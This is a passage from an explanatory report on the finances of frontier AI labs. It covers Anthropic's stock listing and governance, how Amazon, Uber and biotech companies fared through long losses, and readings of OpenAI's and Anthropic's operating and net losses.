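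On those figures, Anthropic sold between 5 and 6 percent of itself, compared with 8 percent for $30 billion in February. Selling every share at the first day's closing price would have raised about $14 billion more.

The buyers have very little control over the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the last version of its prospectus before the shares were priced, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company. Anthropic's seven co-founders together hold a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. So outside shareholders couldn't elect a single director against the founders' wishes, even if they all voted together.

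Some large business partners hold shares with no votes. The founders may also have final authority over the trust. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that they can overrule it with the employees' support.

This structure makes a hostile takeover practically impossible, which removes one of the reasons Stein gave for managers to worry about the share price. Bernstein's measure would still misleadingly count Anthropic among the less protected companies, because Dario Amodei is chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei chairs the board.

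Voting rights don't remove the other reason, the need to sell more shares. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion before the listing and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. If future revenue doesn't cover those commitments, Anthropic will have to return to investors, and the price they offer will matter a great deal. Employees who own shares will care about the price too. Semafor reported that the listing created thousands of millionaires, and some of them may leave, as Bernstein's inventors did.

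### Long-term aims and profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors are legally required to balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity." The directors decide how much weight each gets, and Anthropic does not promise in its prospectus to put its mission before profit.

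Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) thought this gave the company wide leeway. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the test would come when the public benefit became costly. There is little experience to go on because the few listed companies with this legal form, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller.

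Before the listing, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's legal form might make some investors pay less for its shares. The first day's trading showed no obvious sign of this, but nobody can observe what shares in an ordinary company with the same business would have sold for.

Anthropic also warned buyers about its technology, listing "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" among the risks (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the risk section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's. Mowshowitz still thought that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. He read the prospectus as meaning that the company would not slow its most advanced work unless the whole industry did.

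On November 30, eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had slowed down slightly on its own. The company had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developer intends). He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research was continuing. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

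The delay shows that a newly listed lab can postpone its most important project without asking its shareholders. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic will accept lower profits, because starting a training run later can even raise current profits if the lab uses the idle machines to serve customers. The pause in releases is a clearer sacrifice because a new model could have brought in revenue soon. Both the delay and the pause are small so far. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

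### The fall in AI shares

Anthropic listed during a sharp fall in the value of AI companies. The Nasdaq Composite stock index dropped 5.5 percent on November 5 and closed about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Reuters reported that investors were worried about how AI companies would finance themselves and whether the spending would pay off. They also feared that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

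US indexes were at seven-month lows on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. By the end of November, an index of chip makers had lost a quarter of its value in two months. After another drop on December 4, the Nasdaq Composite was slightly lower than it had been a month earlier.

No frontier lab seems to have said it is cutting research because of this. Anthropic went ahead with its listing two weeks after the worst day and sold its shares above the expected range. Amodei gave safety as the reason for the training delay.

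Anthropic's share price would also have to fall a long way before it limited research. At the first day's closing price, the company was worth about $1.7 trillion, so raising another $50 billion would mean selling about 3 percent of it. If the price halved, it would have to sell about 6 percent. The greater danger is that investors become unwilling to buy at all, as they do when the market closes in Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model. Heavy demand for Anthropic's shares in a falling market suggests that this had not happened by late November.

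### OpenAI's plans

OpenAI intends to list in 2027. In June 2026 Axios thought OpenAI's prospectus would probably be public by the time Anthropic priced its shares, but by July OpenAI had reportedly postponed its listing to 2027, according to *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026). The autumn sell-off came months later, so it can't have caused the postponement, though falling share prices could still lead to another one.

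Altman told Semafor in the week of Anthropic's listing that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Like Anthropic, OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, so its directors will have legal room to put other aims ahead of the next quarter's profit. Until it lists, it will have to keep raising research money privately.

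## How have earlier companies that ran long losses turned out?

People who defend the AI labs' losses often mention Amazon, which lost money for years before becoming one of the most valuable companies in the world. Its value as a precedent depends on what its losses paid for. Amazon spent much of the money on warehouses and acquisitions, while Uber spent heavily to attract riders and drivers. The closest match to a frontier lab is a biotechnology company, which may do ten years of research before it sells anything.

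### Amazon

Amazon's *2001 Annual Report* (2002) reprints founder Jeff Bezos's letter to shareholders about 1997, the year the company listed. He said Amazon would put growth ahead of profit for the time being because it needed scale to reach its potential. If he had to choose between making the accounts look good and maximizing the present value of future cash, he wrote, "we'll take the cash flows." Amazon reported a loss every year until 2003.

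| $ million | Sales | Gross profit | Operating result | Net result | Cash and securities at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 148 | 29 | −33 | −31 | 125 |
| 1998 | 610 | 134 | −109 | −125 | 373 |
| 1999 | 1,640 | 291 | −606 | −720 | 706 |
| 2000 | 2,762 | 656 | −864 | −1,411 | 1,101 |
| 2001 | 3,122 | 799 | −412 | −567 | 997 |
| 2002 | 3,933 | 993 | +64 | −149 | 1,301 |
| 2003 | 5,264 | 1,257 | +271 | +35 | 1,395 |

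Amazon's net losses up to 2002 came to about $3.0 billion, but much of that was not cash. From 1999 to 2001 its net losses totaled $2.7 billion, while its operations used only $341 million of cash, not counting what it paid for buildings, equipment and other companies.

Over the same three years, Amazon's operating costs, excluding goods and shipping, came to $3.6 billion. Technology and website content, the only part that resembled research, took 18 percent of this. Warehouses and customer service took 28 percent and marketing 14 percent. Another 20 percent was the price of companies Amazon had bought, which it deducted over several years.

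Bezos was right that scale would bring Amazon closer to profit. In 1999 the company earned 18 cents of gross profit on each dollar of sales and spent 39 cents on warehouses, marketing, technology and administration. By 2001 gross profit had risen to 26 cents. Those costs had fallen to 27 cents per dollar of sales because sales had nearly doubled while total spending on them had grown by less than a third.

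Amazon nearly ran out of money before it made a profit. In February 2000, a few weeks before the dot-com bubble burst, it sold $681 million of convertible bonds. In June, Ravi Suria, an analyst at the investment bank Lehman Brothers, questioned whether it could pay its debts. His report and other analysts' doubts about Amazon's growth drove its shares down more than 19 percent in a day, according to *Street eyes Amazon's credit* (Richtmyer, 2000). The next month, Suria wrote that Amazon might already have been out of business without the bond sale, as Knowledge at Wharton reported. Amazon's figures for the end of 2000 support his view. It had $1.1 billion in cash and securities and owed its suppliers $485 million. Without the bonds, it would have had about $420 million, too little to pay them.

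Suria's next forecast was much less accurate. In *Revisiting Amazon's Liquidity Issues*, Suria, Tung and Kim (2001) expected Amazon's cash and securities to shrink to $125 million by the end of 2001, but Amazon finished the year with $997 million. According to the Los Angeles Times (2001), an Amazon spokesman had already told reporters that an earlier prediction of Suria's "missed by $1.1 billion".

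Suria and his colleagues were wrong partly because they assumed that suppliers would lose confidence and demand faster payment. They forecast that Amazon's debts to suppliers would fall by $230 million. If the suppliers had believed the forecast, it might have come true. Amazon's working capital, roughly its cash and inventory minus its short-term debts, did fall from $386 million to $251 million in the first three months of 2001, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long Amazon.com Tale Still Written in Red Ink*.

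Amazon survived partly by spending less. In early 2001 it announced about 1,300 job cuts and closed a warehouse in Georgia, and it cut technology spending by a tenth that year. Sales growth slowed from 68 percent to 13 percent. Its shares, which had reached $113 in the boom, fell as low as $5.97. Although the company succeeded, anyone who bought at the top waited about ten years to get their money back.

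### Uber

Uber's losses were about eleven times as large. The ride-hailing company had lost a total of $32.8 billion by the end of 2022 and made its first full-year operating profit, $1.1 billion, in 2023, according to Uber (2024). The total overstates what it cost to build the business, because it includes a $7.0 billion fall in the value of Uber's shares in other companies in 2022. Uber's operating loss that year was $1.8 billion.

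Uber burned about $10.7 billion of cash in its first nine years, a person familiar with its finances told Fortune (2018). Much of this went to keeping fares low and drivers' pay high. Its finance chief told investors that payments to drivers were the main reason it lost at least $1.27 billion in the first half of 2016, according to Fortune (2016). In 2022 it still spent more on sales and marketing ($4.8 billion) than on research ($2.8 billion).

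Riders and drivers can keep two apps on the same phone, so a subsidy may win them only until a rival offers a larger one. Uber gave up its businesses in China and Southeast Asia to local rivals, Didi and Grab, in return for shares in them. It also gave up its most ambitious research project, self-driving cars, agreeing in 2020 to hand the work to another startup, Aurora. In 2022 its Aurora shares lost $3.0 billion in value.

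The spending paid off in the markets where Uber stayed. Its free cash flow, the cash from its business after buying equipment, rose from $0.4 billion in 2022 to $10 billion in 2025 (Uber, 2026). Balance sheets on edgar.tools' *Uber Technologies, Inc* page suggest that it had recovered about two-thirds of its accumulated losses by the end of 2025, though partly through one-off tax benefits and gains on shares. Even Horan (2025), a persistent critic, puts the improvement in Uber's results at $8 billion in *Can Uber Ever Deliver?*.

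If the average dollar of the $10.7 billion Uber burned was spent in 2016, investors who wanted 20 percent a year needed that money to be worth about $55 billion by the end of 2025, and Uber burned billions more after 2018. A company producing $10 billion of free cash a year could well be worth that much, so the early losses look like a good investment in hindsight. They are weak evidence for research spending, though, because Uber mostly used the money to build a large network of riders and drivers.

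### Biotechnology

*Comparing long-term value creation after biotech and non-biotech IPOs, 1997–2016* (Cleary, McNamee and colleagues, 2021) followed 319 companies that were developing drugs when they listed on Nasdaq. The median company had annual revenue of $10.1 million and lost $36.2 million a year, slightly more than the $32.9 million it spent on research.

Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School thought the biotech industry had done badly from running long losses. By his count in *Can Science Be a Business?* (2006), it had taken in more than $300 billion over 30 years. The combined operating income of its public companies first rose above zero in 2002 and reached about $2.5 billion in 2004, on sales of just over $35 billion, according to Wilan's *The Benefit of Longer-term Biotech Deals*. Without Amgen, the industry's most successful company, the 2004 figure would have been negative.

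In a strategy+business interview, Gary Pisano blamed the way investors fund the industry. A new drug takes about ten years and a billion dollars, but most venture capitalists think about three years ahead and want to sell their shares early. They also tend to start a new company for every promising idea. Each company then has to learn from the beginning, and when a drug fails, hardly anyone else sees the data, so companies repeat each other's mistakes.

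Pisano also found that biotech companies were no more productive at research than large drug companies. A reply in the trade publication GEN (2007) pointed out that in his own figures biotech companies' research spending per new drug fell from $2.0 billion in 1985 to $1.2 billion in 2004. But the figure for the 20 largest drug companies fell further, from $4.3 billion to $1.3 billion, which almost eliminated biotech's early advantage.

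Pisano's profit figures make the industry look somewhat worse than it was for investors. In Cleary and colleagues' sample, 92 companies helped develop at least one approved drug, and larger companies had bought 46 of those companies by the end of 2016. After an acquisition, the buyer reports the drug's profits, but the biotech company's shareholders have already received their gain in the sale price.

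Cleary and colleagues paired each biotech company with a company from another industry that had listed at almost the same time. The table ranks their totals, in 2016 prices.

| $ billion | 319 biotech companies | 319 other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised up to and including the listing | 61 | 102 |
| Value at the end of the first trading day | 122 | 420 |
| Money raised later by selling more shares | 101 | 76 |
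| Value at the end, including dividends and share buybacks | 254 | 588 |

By the end of their first trading day, the biotech companies were worth twice the money they had raised, and the others were worth four times as much. After that the two groups did about equally well. Each dollar of first-day value and money raised later became $1.14 in the biotech companies and $1.19 in the others. Cleary and colleagues conclude that biotech is no riskier than other new listings for people who buy shares on the stock market, and these totals support that conclusion. But the private investors who paid for the earlier research got much less for their money than those in other industries.

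In both groups, slightly more than half of the companies ended up worth less than on their first day, partly because investors often pay most for the least developed science. McNamee and Ledley (2013), in *Translational Science by Public Biotechnology Companies in the IPO “Class of 2000”*, studied biotech companies that listed in 2000. Those with the least mature technologies had the highest valuations, but they failed to turn those technologies into products over the next ten years.

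A company can fail even when its drug works. Dendreon won US approval in 2010 for Provenge, a $93,000 prostate cancer treatment. It had to make each dose from the patient's own cells, and production used more than half of its sales revenue. Sales settled at about $300 million a year, far below investors' hopes, and Dendreon could not repay about $620 million of debt. It filed for bankruptcy in November 2014, and the drug company Valeant bought most of the business for about $495 million.

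Biotech companies also have to cut research when investors lose interest. A widely followed fund of US biotech shares lost more than 60 percent of its value between February 2021 and May 2022. Companies that had planned to sell more shares had to make their cash last, and many dropped early projects to protect the one closest to sale. The trade publication Fierce Biotech counted 119 rounds of layoffs in 2022 and 187 in 2023. Some of these companies also had bad trial results, so falling share prices didn't cause all of the cuts.

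### Getting big fast

During the dot-com boom, many founders and investors believed that the first company to get big in an online market would keep it. Webvan, an online grocer, is the best-known company that failed after acting on this belief. In 1999, the year it opened its first warehouse, it agreed to spend about $1 billion on 26 more like it and raised about $375 million by going public. It never had enough customers to use the first warehouse's full capacity. Webvan went bankrupt in July 2001 after losing more than $800 million.

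In an invented example, a warehouse that costs $80,000 a day to run and can handle 8,000 orders a day costs $10 an order when it is full, but $40 an order when it is a quarter full. If each order brings in a gross profit of $25, the full warehouse makes money and the other loses $15 an order. Building more warehouses increases the loss until enough customers arrive. Amazon took a similar risk, but its sales grew fast enough to fill most of its buildings, and it closed one it didn't need.

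Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2007), in *Was There Too Little Entry During the Dot Com Era?*, studied startups that had sent business plans to a venture fund. Nearly half of the startups were still operating five years later, a survival rate no worse than in other new industries. They argue that investors put too much money into a few attempts to dominate huge markets and overlooked many smaller businesses that could have made a modest profit.

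This is good evidence that in most online markets, the first company to get big did not end up dominating. It is weaker evidence that growing slowly would have paid investors better, because a company can survive for five years without earning much. Sutton's theory suggests that getting big first should win a market only where customers agree on which product is better. That turned out to be true of search engines but not of most online shops.

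### How often does it work?

Amazon, Uber and Amgen are famous because they succeeded, so estimating how often companies with long losses succeed requires counting all the companies that tried, including those that failed. More than half of the venture-backed startups that Kerr and colleagues counted lost money for their investors, and very few made a large return.

Losses are now normal even among companies that reach the stock market. The finance professor Jay Ritter tracks the share of new US listings with negative earnings in *Initial Public Offerings* (2026). The figures below are from *The Summer of Mega-IPOs*, an article by the investment adviser Carson Group that seems to draw on his tables.

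| Year of listing | Share of companies that had lost money over the previous year |
|---|---|
| 1980–1989 | 19% |
| 1990–1998 | 32% |
| 1999–2000 | 78% |
| 2001–2025 | 61% |

From 2011 to 2025 the share was 70 percent. Part of the rise must come from biotech listings and from companies staying private until they need a lot of money, so the rise doesn't prove that investors have become careless.

Investors who bought newly listed shares at the end of the first trading day and held them for three years earned 19.1 percent on average, while the market returned about 40 percent. These figures cover both profitable and unprofitable companies. Shares rose on the first day by an average of 26.7 percent for companies with losses and 13.3 percent for those with profits, so loss-making companies sold their shares further below the first day's closing price. The buyers who received shares at the offer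 price made that gain, some of which the company could otherwise have spent on research.

This seems to conflict with Gu and colleagues' finding that shares in companies with large research budgets and accounting losses did very well. But they studied companies at any point after listing, while the three-year returns begin on the day when enthusiasm is often highest. Their group of good performers also left out companies that still showed a loss after the accounting correction, as many young biotech companies with little revenue would.

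Combining two of the studies gives a rough idea of the odds. About 10 to 13 percent of the venture-backed startups that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf followed reached the stock market, and 47 percent of Cleary and colleagues' biotech companies ended up worth more to shareholders than on their first day. If those rates applied to the same startups, about one in twenty would both reach the stock market and gain value for shareholders afterward. The true success rate is higher, because this estimate leaves out startups that investors sold at a profit before listing.

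Long losses aren't typical of the most successful companies either. Microsoft was profitable from early on, and Google made its first annual profit in 2001, three years after it was founded. Large losses are a poor guide for investors looking for the next Amazon, because most successful companies never had them and many failed ones did.

### What carries over to the AI labs

The base rates are probably too pessimistic for OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of the failures in these studies were companies with little or no revenue, while both labs already have many billions of dollars in sales. They are more like Amazon in 1999, which had customers but was not yet profitable. A new AI model also starts bringing in revenue within months, so investors learn much sooner than they do in biotech whether anyone will pay for the research.

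But OpenAI forecast much larger losses than these companies had. Amazon's losses up to 2002 equal only a few weeks of the $74 billion operating loss forecast for 2028, and Uber's equal about five months. One bond sale of $681 million was enough to save Amazon, while OpenAI would need about a hundred times as much outside funding for a year like 2028.

Amazon could also get by on a thin gross margin because its other costs grew much more slowly than its sales. Each extra customer costs a lab some computing, as each extra order cost Amazon a book and its postage, but a lab's research costs have been growing too. OpenAI's total compute has grown about as fast as its revenue, so growth has not yet eased the burden of its costs as it did for Amazon between 1999 and 2001.

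The most important difference is probably how quickly the products age. When Amazon cut its technology spending in 2001, its warehouses, software and customers' habits stayed useful, and its sales kept growing. A successful drug typically has more than ten years on the market before copies arrive, but leading AI models on OpenRouter lose ground to newer ones within weeks. An AI lab that ran short of money and cut its research might soon have less to sell, unless its rivals had to cut theirs at the same time.

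## What do the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic show?

Until 2026, outsiders had to judge the two labs' losses from forecasts and from figures that investors passed to reporters. That year Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer and one of the AI industry's harshest critics, published the main lines of OpenAI's audited accounts for 2024 and 2025 in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, and the Financial Times confirmed them. Anthropic put its accounts in the prospectus for its listing, which it filed on October 26, and added its third-quarter results a week later.

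### OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 |
| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
| Administration | −0.91 | −1.57 |
| Operating loss | −8.78 | −20.92 |
| Net loss | −8.84 | −60.35 |
| Part of the net loss that falls on OpenAI's own shareholders | −5.09 | −38.53 |

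OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold in 2025, and its gross margin rose from 28 to 43 percent. Research spending grew only 2.5-fold, so it fell from $2.11 to $1.47 per dollar of revenue. Sales and marketing spending rose from $0.30 to $0.44 per dollar of revenue.

About half of the $34 billion that OpenAI spent in 2025 went to Microsoft. That included $6.0 billion of the cost of revenue, about 81 percent of that line, as Cape Fear Advisors noted in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Another $10.6 billion was for research, and Zitron thinks most of it went to training models. The remaining $8.6 billion of the research budget had to cover researchers' pay and purchases from other suppliers. Research spending therefore includes more than the cost of training, though commentators often treat the two as equal.

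### Four figures for one year's loss

People have put OpenAI's loss for 2025 at $8 billion, $21 billion, $38.5 billion and $60 billion.

| Loss in 2025 | What it measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| $20.9 billion | Operating loss | Interest, and changes in the value of investments that can turn into shares |
| $60.4 billion | Net loss | Nothing, but most of it isn't cash |
| $38.5 billion | Net loss falling on OpenAI's own shareholders | $21.8 billion falling on other owners |
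| About $8 billion | Probably cash burn | Pay in shares, wear on equipment, and bills OpenAI hasn't paid yet |

The increase from $20.9 billion to $60.4 billion comes mainly from a $41.6 billion charge for convertible interests and warrants. These give their holders a right to OpenAI shares and, like Larch's convertible notes, became more valuable as the company did. Smaller items, such as interest income, reduced the loss by about $2 billion.

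Zitron describes the next step, down to $38.5 billion, as OpenAI removing costs, and found a similar adjustment in the 2024 accounts unclear. This is probably ordinary accounting. A company that controls a business but doesn't own all of it includes the whole loss in its accounts, then states how much falls on the other owners. The $21.8 billion is still a loss, but the other owners bear it. Zitron's headline figure of "nearly 8X" is the growth in the shareholders' part of the loss between the two years, while the operating loss grew 2.4-fold.

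The $8 billion figure came from an unnamed person who spoke to the Financial Times. Ed Elson of Prof G Media, a business newsletter and podcast company, objected that OpenAI's recurring loss couldn't be smaller than its operating loss, so somebody was confused or lying. A reader replied that the $8 billion was probably the cash OpenAI used. This seems right, because an operating loss can be far larger than the cash a company uses. At the end of 2025, for example, OpenAI still owed Microsoft $3.6 billion.

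OpenAI ended 2025 with nearly $25 billion in cash, enough for about three years if it burns $8 billion a year but little more than one if it burns $21 billion. Cash burn is a poor measure of what the business costs, mainly because it ignores pay in shares. If OpenAI paid an engineer $1 million in cash and the engineer used it to buy new OpenAI shares, the salary would be an expense, even though the company would end up with the same cash as if it had given the engineer the shares directly. The operating loss is the most useful of the four figures for judging whether research pays.

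### OpenAI's losses in 2026

The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported the 2026 figures, which come from results that OpenAI gave its investors. Nobody has published audited accounts for this period.

| $ billion | Revenue | Operating loss | Adjusted operating loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 5.7 | 9.3 | – |
| April–June | 6.7 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| July–September | 10 | – | 10.9 |

The $12.3 billion loss includes pay in shares, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI二季度营收增长18%，但亏损加剧* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's report. The $10.9 billion is an adjusted figure, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Adjusted Operating Loss Rises to About $10.9 Billion* (2026). On the adjusted measure, OpenAI's loss rose from $10.1 billion, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, although comparing the $12.3 billion with the $10.9 billion would suggest that it shrank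 over the summer. Revenue grew faster than the adjusted loss, which fell from $1.51 to $1.09 for each dollar of revenue.

In the first six months of 2026 OpenAI lost $21.6 billion from operations, more than in the whole of 2025.

### Would OpenAI make money without its research?

In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would be very profitable if it didn't pay for training. Taking the whole research line out of the 2025 accounts leaves

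13.07 − 7.50 − 5.73 − 1.57 = −1.73,

a loss of about $1.7 billion. The same sum for 2024 gives a loss of $1.0 billion. If "training" means only the $10.6 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft for research, the 2025 loss without it would still have been $10.3 billion. Lightcap's reported "pretty close" was nearer the mark than Altman's "very profitable".

The $1.7 billion is less decisive than it looks for two reasons. Sales and marketing spending grew fivefold in 2025, partly because OpenAI chose to try to win customers early. If it had grown only as fast as revenue, it would have been $3.9 billion, and OpenAI would have roughly broken even excluding research costs. This spending may also include some of the cost of serving people who use ChatGPT for free, since $527 million of it went to Microsoft, which mainly sells OpenAI computing.

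The other complication is pay in shares. OpenAI's two loss figures for the second quarter of 2026 differ by $2.2 billion, and most of that is probably stock pay. If OpenAI gave more than $1.7 billion of shares to staff outside research in 2025, leaving out both research and stock pay would turn that year's loss into a small profit. That would mean OpenAI could keep running without new cash, but its shareholders would still be paying part of the wages by giving up some of their ownership.

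The pattern seems to have continued into 2026. In the first quarter, OpenAI spent $8.6 billion on research and made a gross profit of $2.2 billion, and its gross margin had fallen to 39 percent, according to *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. Its operating loss was $9.3 billion, so sales and administration must have cost about $2.9 billion. Without research spending, OpenAI would still have lost around $0.7 billion.

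### Anthropic's accounts

OpenAI sorts its costs by purpose, but Anthropic reports a single line for compute and infrastructure that covers both developing models and serving customers. The research firm Sacra points out in its profile *Anthropic* that outsiders can't work out a gross margin from that line. The 2024 and 2025 figures below are Reuters' figures from a draft prospectus, as reported in Dina (2026), *'We must pay Google the difference'*. The 2026 figures are from the updated filing. The "all other" row is calculated by subtraction.

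| $ billion | 2024 | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 0.4 | 4.59 | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 |
| Compute and infrastructure | about −2.4 | −7.33 | −3.39 | −5.56 | −9.86 |
| All other operating costs | about −1 | −5.32 | −3.01 | −5.03 | −7.66 |
| Operating result | −2.98 | −8.06 | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 |

Anthropic made its first quarterly operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter of 2026. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) compares the company to an airline that leases planes. Anthropic orders computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so its costs for the next few quarters are largely fixed and its profit depends on customer demand. In the second quarter, revenue rose 144 percent while compute costs rose 64 percent. In the third, revenue rose 47 percent while compute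 costs rose 77 percent, and Anthropic lost $567 million.

Anthropic mainly blamed $5 billion of computing that it had bought at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. That was half of the quarter's compute bill. It also recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations with company shares. Price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

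Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, or 8 percent of revenue, about the same share as in the second. Compute costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, but Anthropic's other costs, apart from the donations, grew slowly enough to offset the increase. The rise in compute costs is therefore a better guide to the underlying business than the move from profit to loss.

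Anthropic also publishes an "adjusted" operating margin, which leaves out pay in shares and the donation charges. It was 19 percent in the second quarter and 15 percent in the third, which gives adjusted profits of roughly $2.2 billion and $2.5 billion. So the adjusted profit grew slightly in the quarter when the ordinary accounts turned to a loss. Donations explain $2 billion of the third-quarter gap between the adjusted and ordinary results, and the remaining $1.1 billion or so is presumably pay in shares. The adjusted margin helps compare one quarter with the next, but like the $8 billion figure for OpenAI, it leaves out a cost that shareholders bear.

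Anthropic's cash position is stronger than its operating result. Its operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same months of 2025. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in the first half of 2026, leaving about $3.45 billion of free cash flow.

### Why the net loss passed $100 billion

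Over the same nine months in which its operations produced cash, Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion.

| $ billion | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, 2025 | Anthropic, Jan–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating loss | −20.9 | −8.1 | −1.3 |
| Revaluing notes and similar contracts | −41.6 | about −34 | −94.3 |
| Other items | +2.1 | about 0 | −8.5 |
| Net loss | −60.4 | about −42 | −104.0 |

Anthropic had raised some of its money through convertible notes. Suppose one of them will convert into 1 percent of the company. That note was worth $3.8 billion in February 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, and $9.65 billion in May, when they valued it at $965 billion. Because the shares Anthropic owes the holder became worth $5.85 billion more, it has to record a loss of that amount, although it will never pay the holder in cash.

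This kind of loss grows as investors think better of the company. It matters to the other shareholders, because they gave up a piece of Anthropic that turned out to be very valuable. But it records how the owners divide the company, not what the research or computing cost. The charges stop once the notes become shares.

### What counts as revenue

More than 40 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer Claude to their own customers and keep part of the price. Anthropic counts these sales gross (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic, First Read*). If a customer pays Amazon $100 for using Claude and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic records revenue of $100 and a cost of $20. A company that counted net would record revenue of $80. The profit is the same either way, but every ratio that includes revenue changes.

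Strauss and O'Reilly complain that Anthropic doesn't disclose what it pays each cloud company. If the cloud companies keep a fifth of sales on average, Anthropic's revenue would be about 8 or 9 percent lower after subtracting their share. An anonymous *Private Company Research Note* puts the difference at 25 to 30 percent, citing reporting by The Information and comments from OpenAI. For Anthropic's total revenue to fall that much, the cloud companies would have to keep more than half of what their customers pay, which is hard to believe. OpenAI received $303 million from Microsoft in 2025. If this was its share of Microsoft's sales, OpenAI already leaves out Microsoft's share, which makes its revenue look slightly too small compared with Anthropic's. Adjusting for this wouldn't change which company has more revenue, since Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 70 percent higher than OpenAI's.

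Both companies also quote annualized revenue, a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve. Anthropic's was $9 billion at the end of 2025, about twice its revenue for that year. OpenAI's was about $50 billion in October 2026, which Landymore says was $20 billion less than the figure it had given investors a month before.

Anthropic's costs will become harder to read as well. It used to buy nearly all its computing as a service and record the expense as the capacity became available. It now also leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases connected with the chip maker Broadcom, and it will spread those costs over several years, as Larch did with its packing machine. (What happens if revenue falls short of these commitments is a separate matter.)

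### Research as a share of revenue

OpenAI's research cost 211 percent of its revenue in 2024, 147 percent in 2025 and 151 percent in the first quarter of 2026, so the fall seems to have stopped. The only figure for Anthropic is an Epoch AI estimate, based on reports in The Information, that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, or 89 percent of revenue. The closest comparable figure for OpenAI, its research payments to Microsoft, is 81 percent. By these measures, the two labs spent similar shares of their revenue on research in 2025, and the total operating costs both report support this.

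| Operating costs for each dollar of revenue | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $3.37 | about $9 |
| 2025 | $2.60 | $2.76 |
| January–March 2026 | $2.63 | $1.35 |
| April–June 2026 | $2.84 | $0.92 |
| July–September 2026, adjusted | $2.09 | $0.85 |

The two companies' research spending, as a share of revenue, diverged in 2026. Anthropic spent at most 92 percent of its revenue on research in the second quarter. The true share must be far lower, because that limit assumes the company spent nothing on serving customers, sales or administration. OpenAI had spent 151 percent of its revenue on research a few months earlier.

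Anthropic's second-quarter profit probably came in part from underestimating demand, and it doesn't mean that the company decided to do less research. Orders placed a year or more earlier had fixed most of its costs for the period, and its revenue then more than doubled in a single quarter. The high price it paid for extra computing over the summer suggests that it wanted more than it had.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

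Two Chinese AI developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in January 2026, and their documents separate research compute from inference. Epoch AI's breakdown leaves out financing costs and revaluations.

| $ million | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 53 | 27 |
| Research compute | −142 | −183 |
| Inference compute | −38 | −9 |
| Staff | −48 | −72 |
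| Other | −86 | −48 |
| Loss | −261 | −285 |

MiniMax spent $5.90 for each dollar of revenue and Z.ai spent $11.60. Their research compute alone cost 2.7 and 6.8 times their revenue. For every dollar spent running models for customers, MiniMax spent $3.70 on research compute and Z.ai spent about $20, whereas OpenAI paid Microsoft about $1.75 for research. Developing a model costs the same however many people use it, so research is the heaviest burden for the companies with the fewest customers. The comparison covers only a handful of companies, and the two Chinese companies were at an early stage, but it fits the idea that a lab needs large sales before it can afford its research.

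Without research compute costs, MiniMax would still have lost $119 million and Z.ai $102 million, each more than twice the company's revenue, though some of their staff costs were for researchers.

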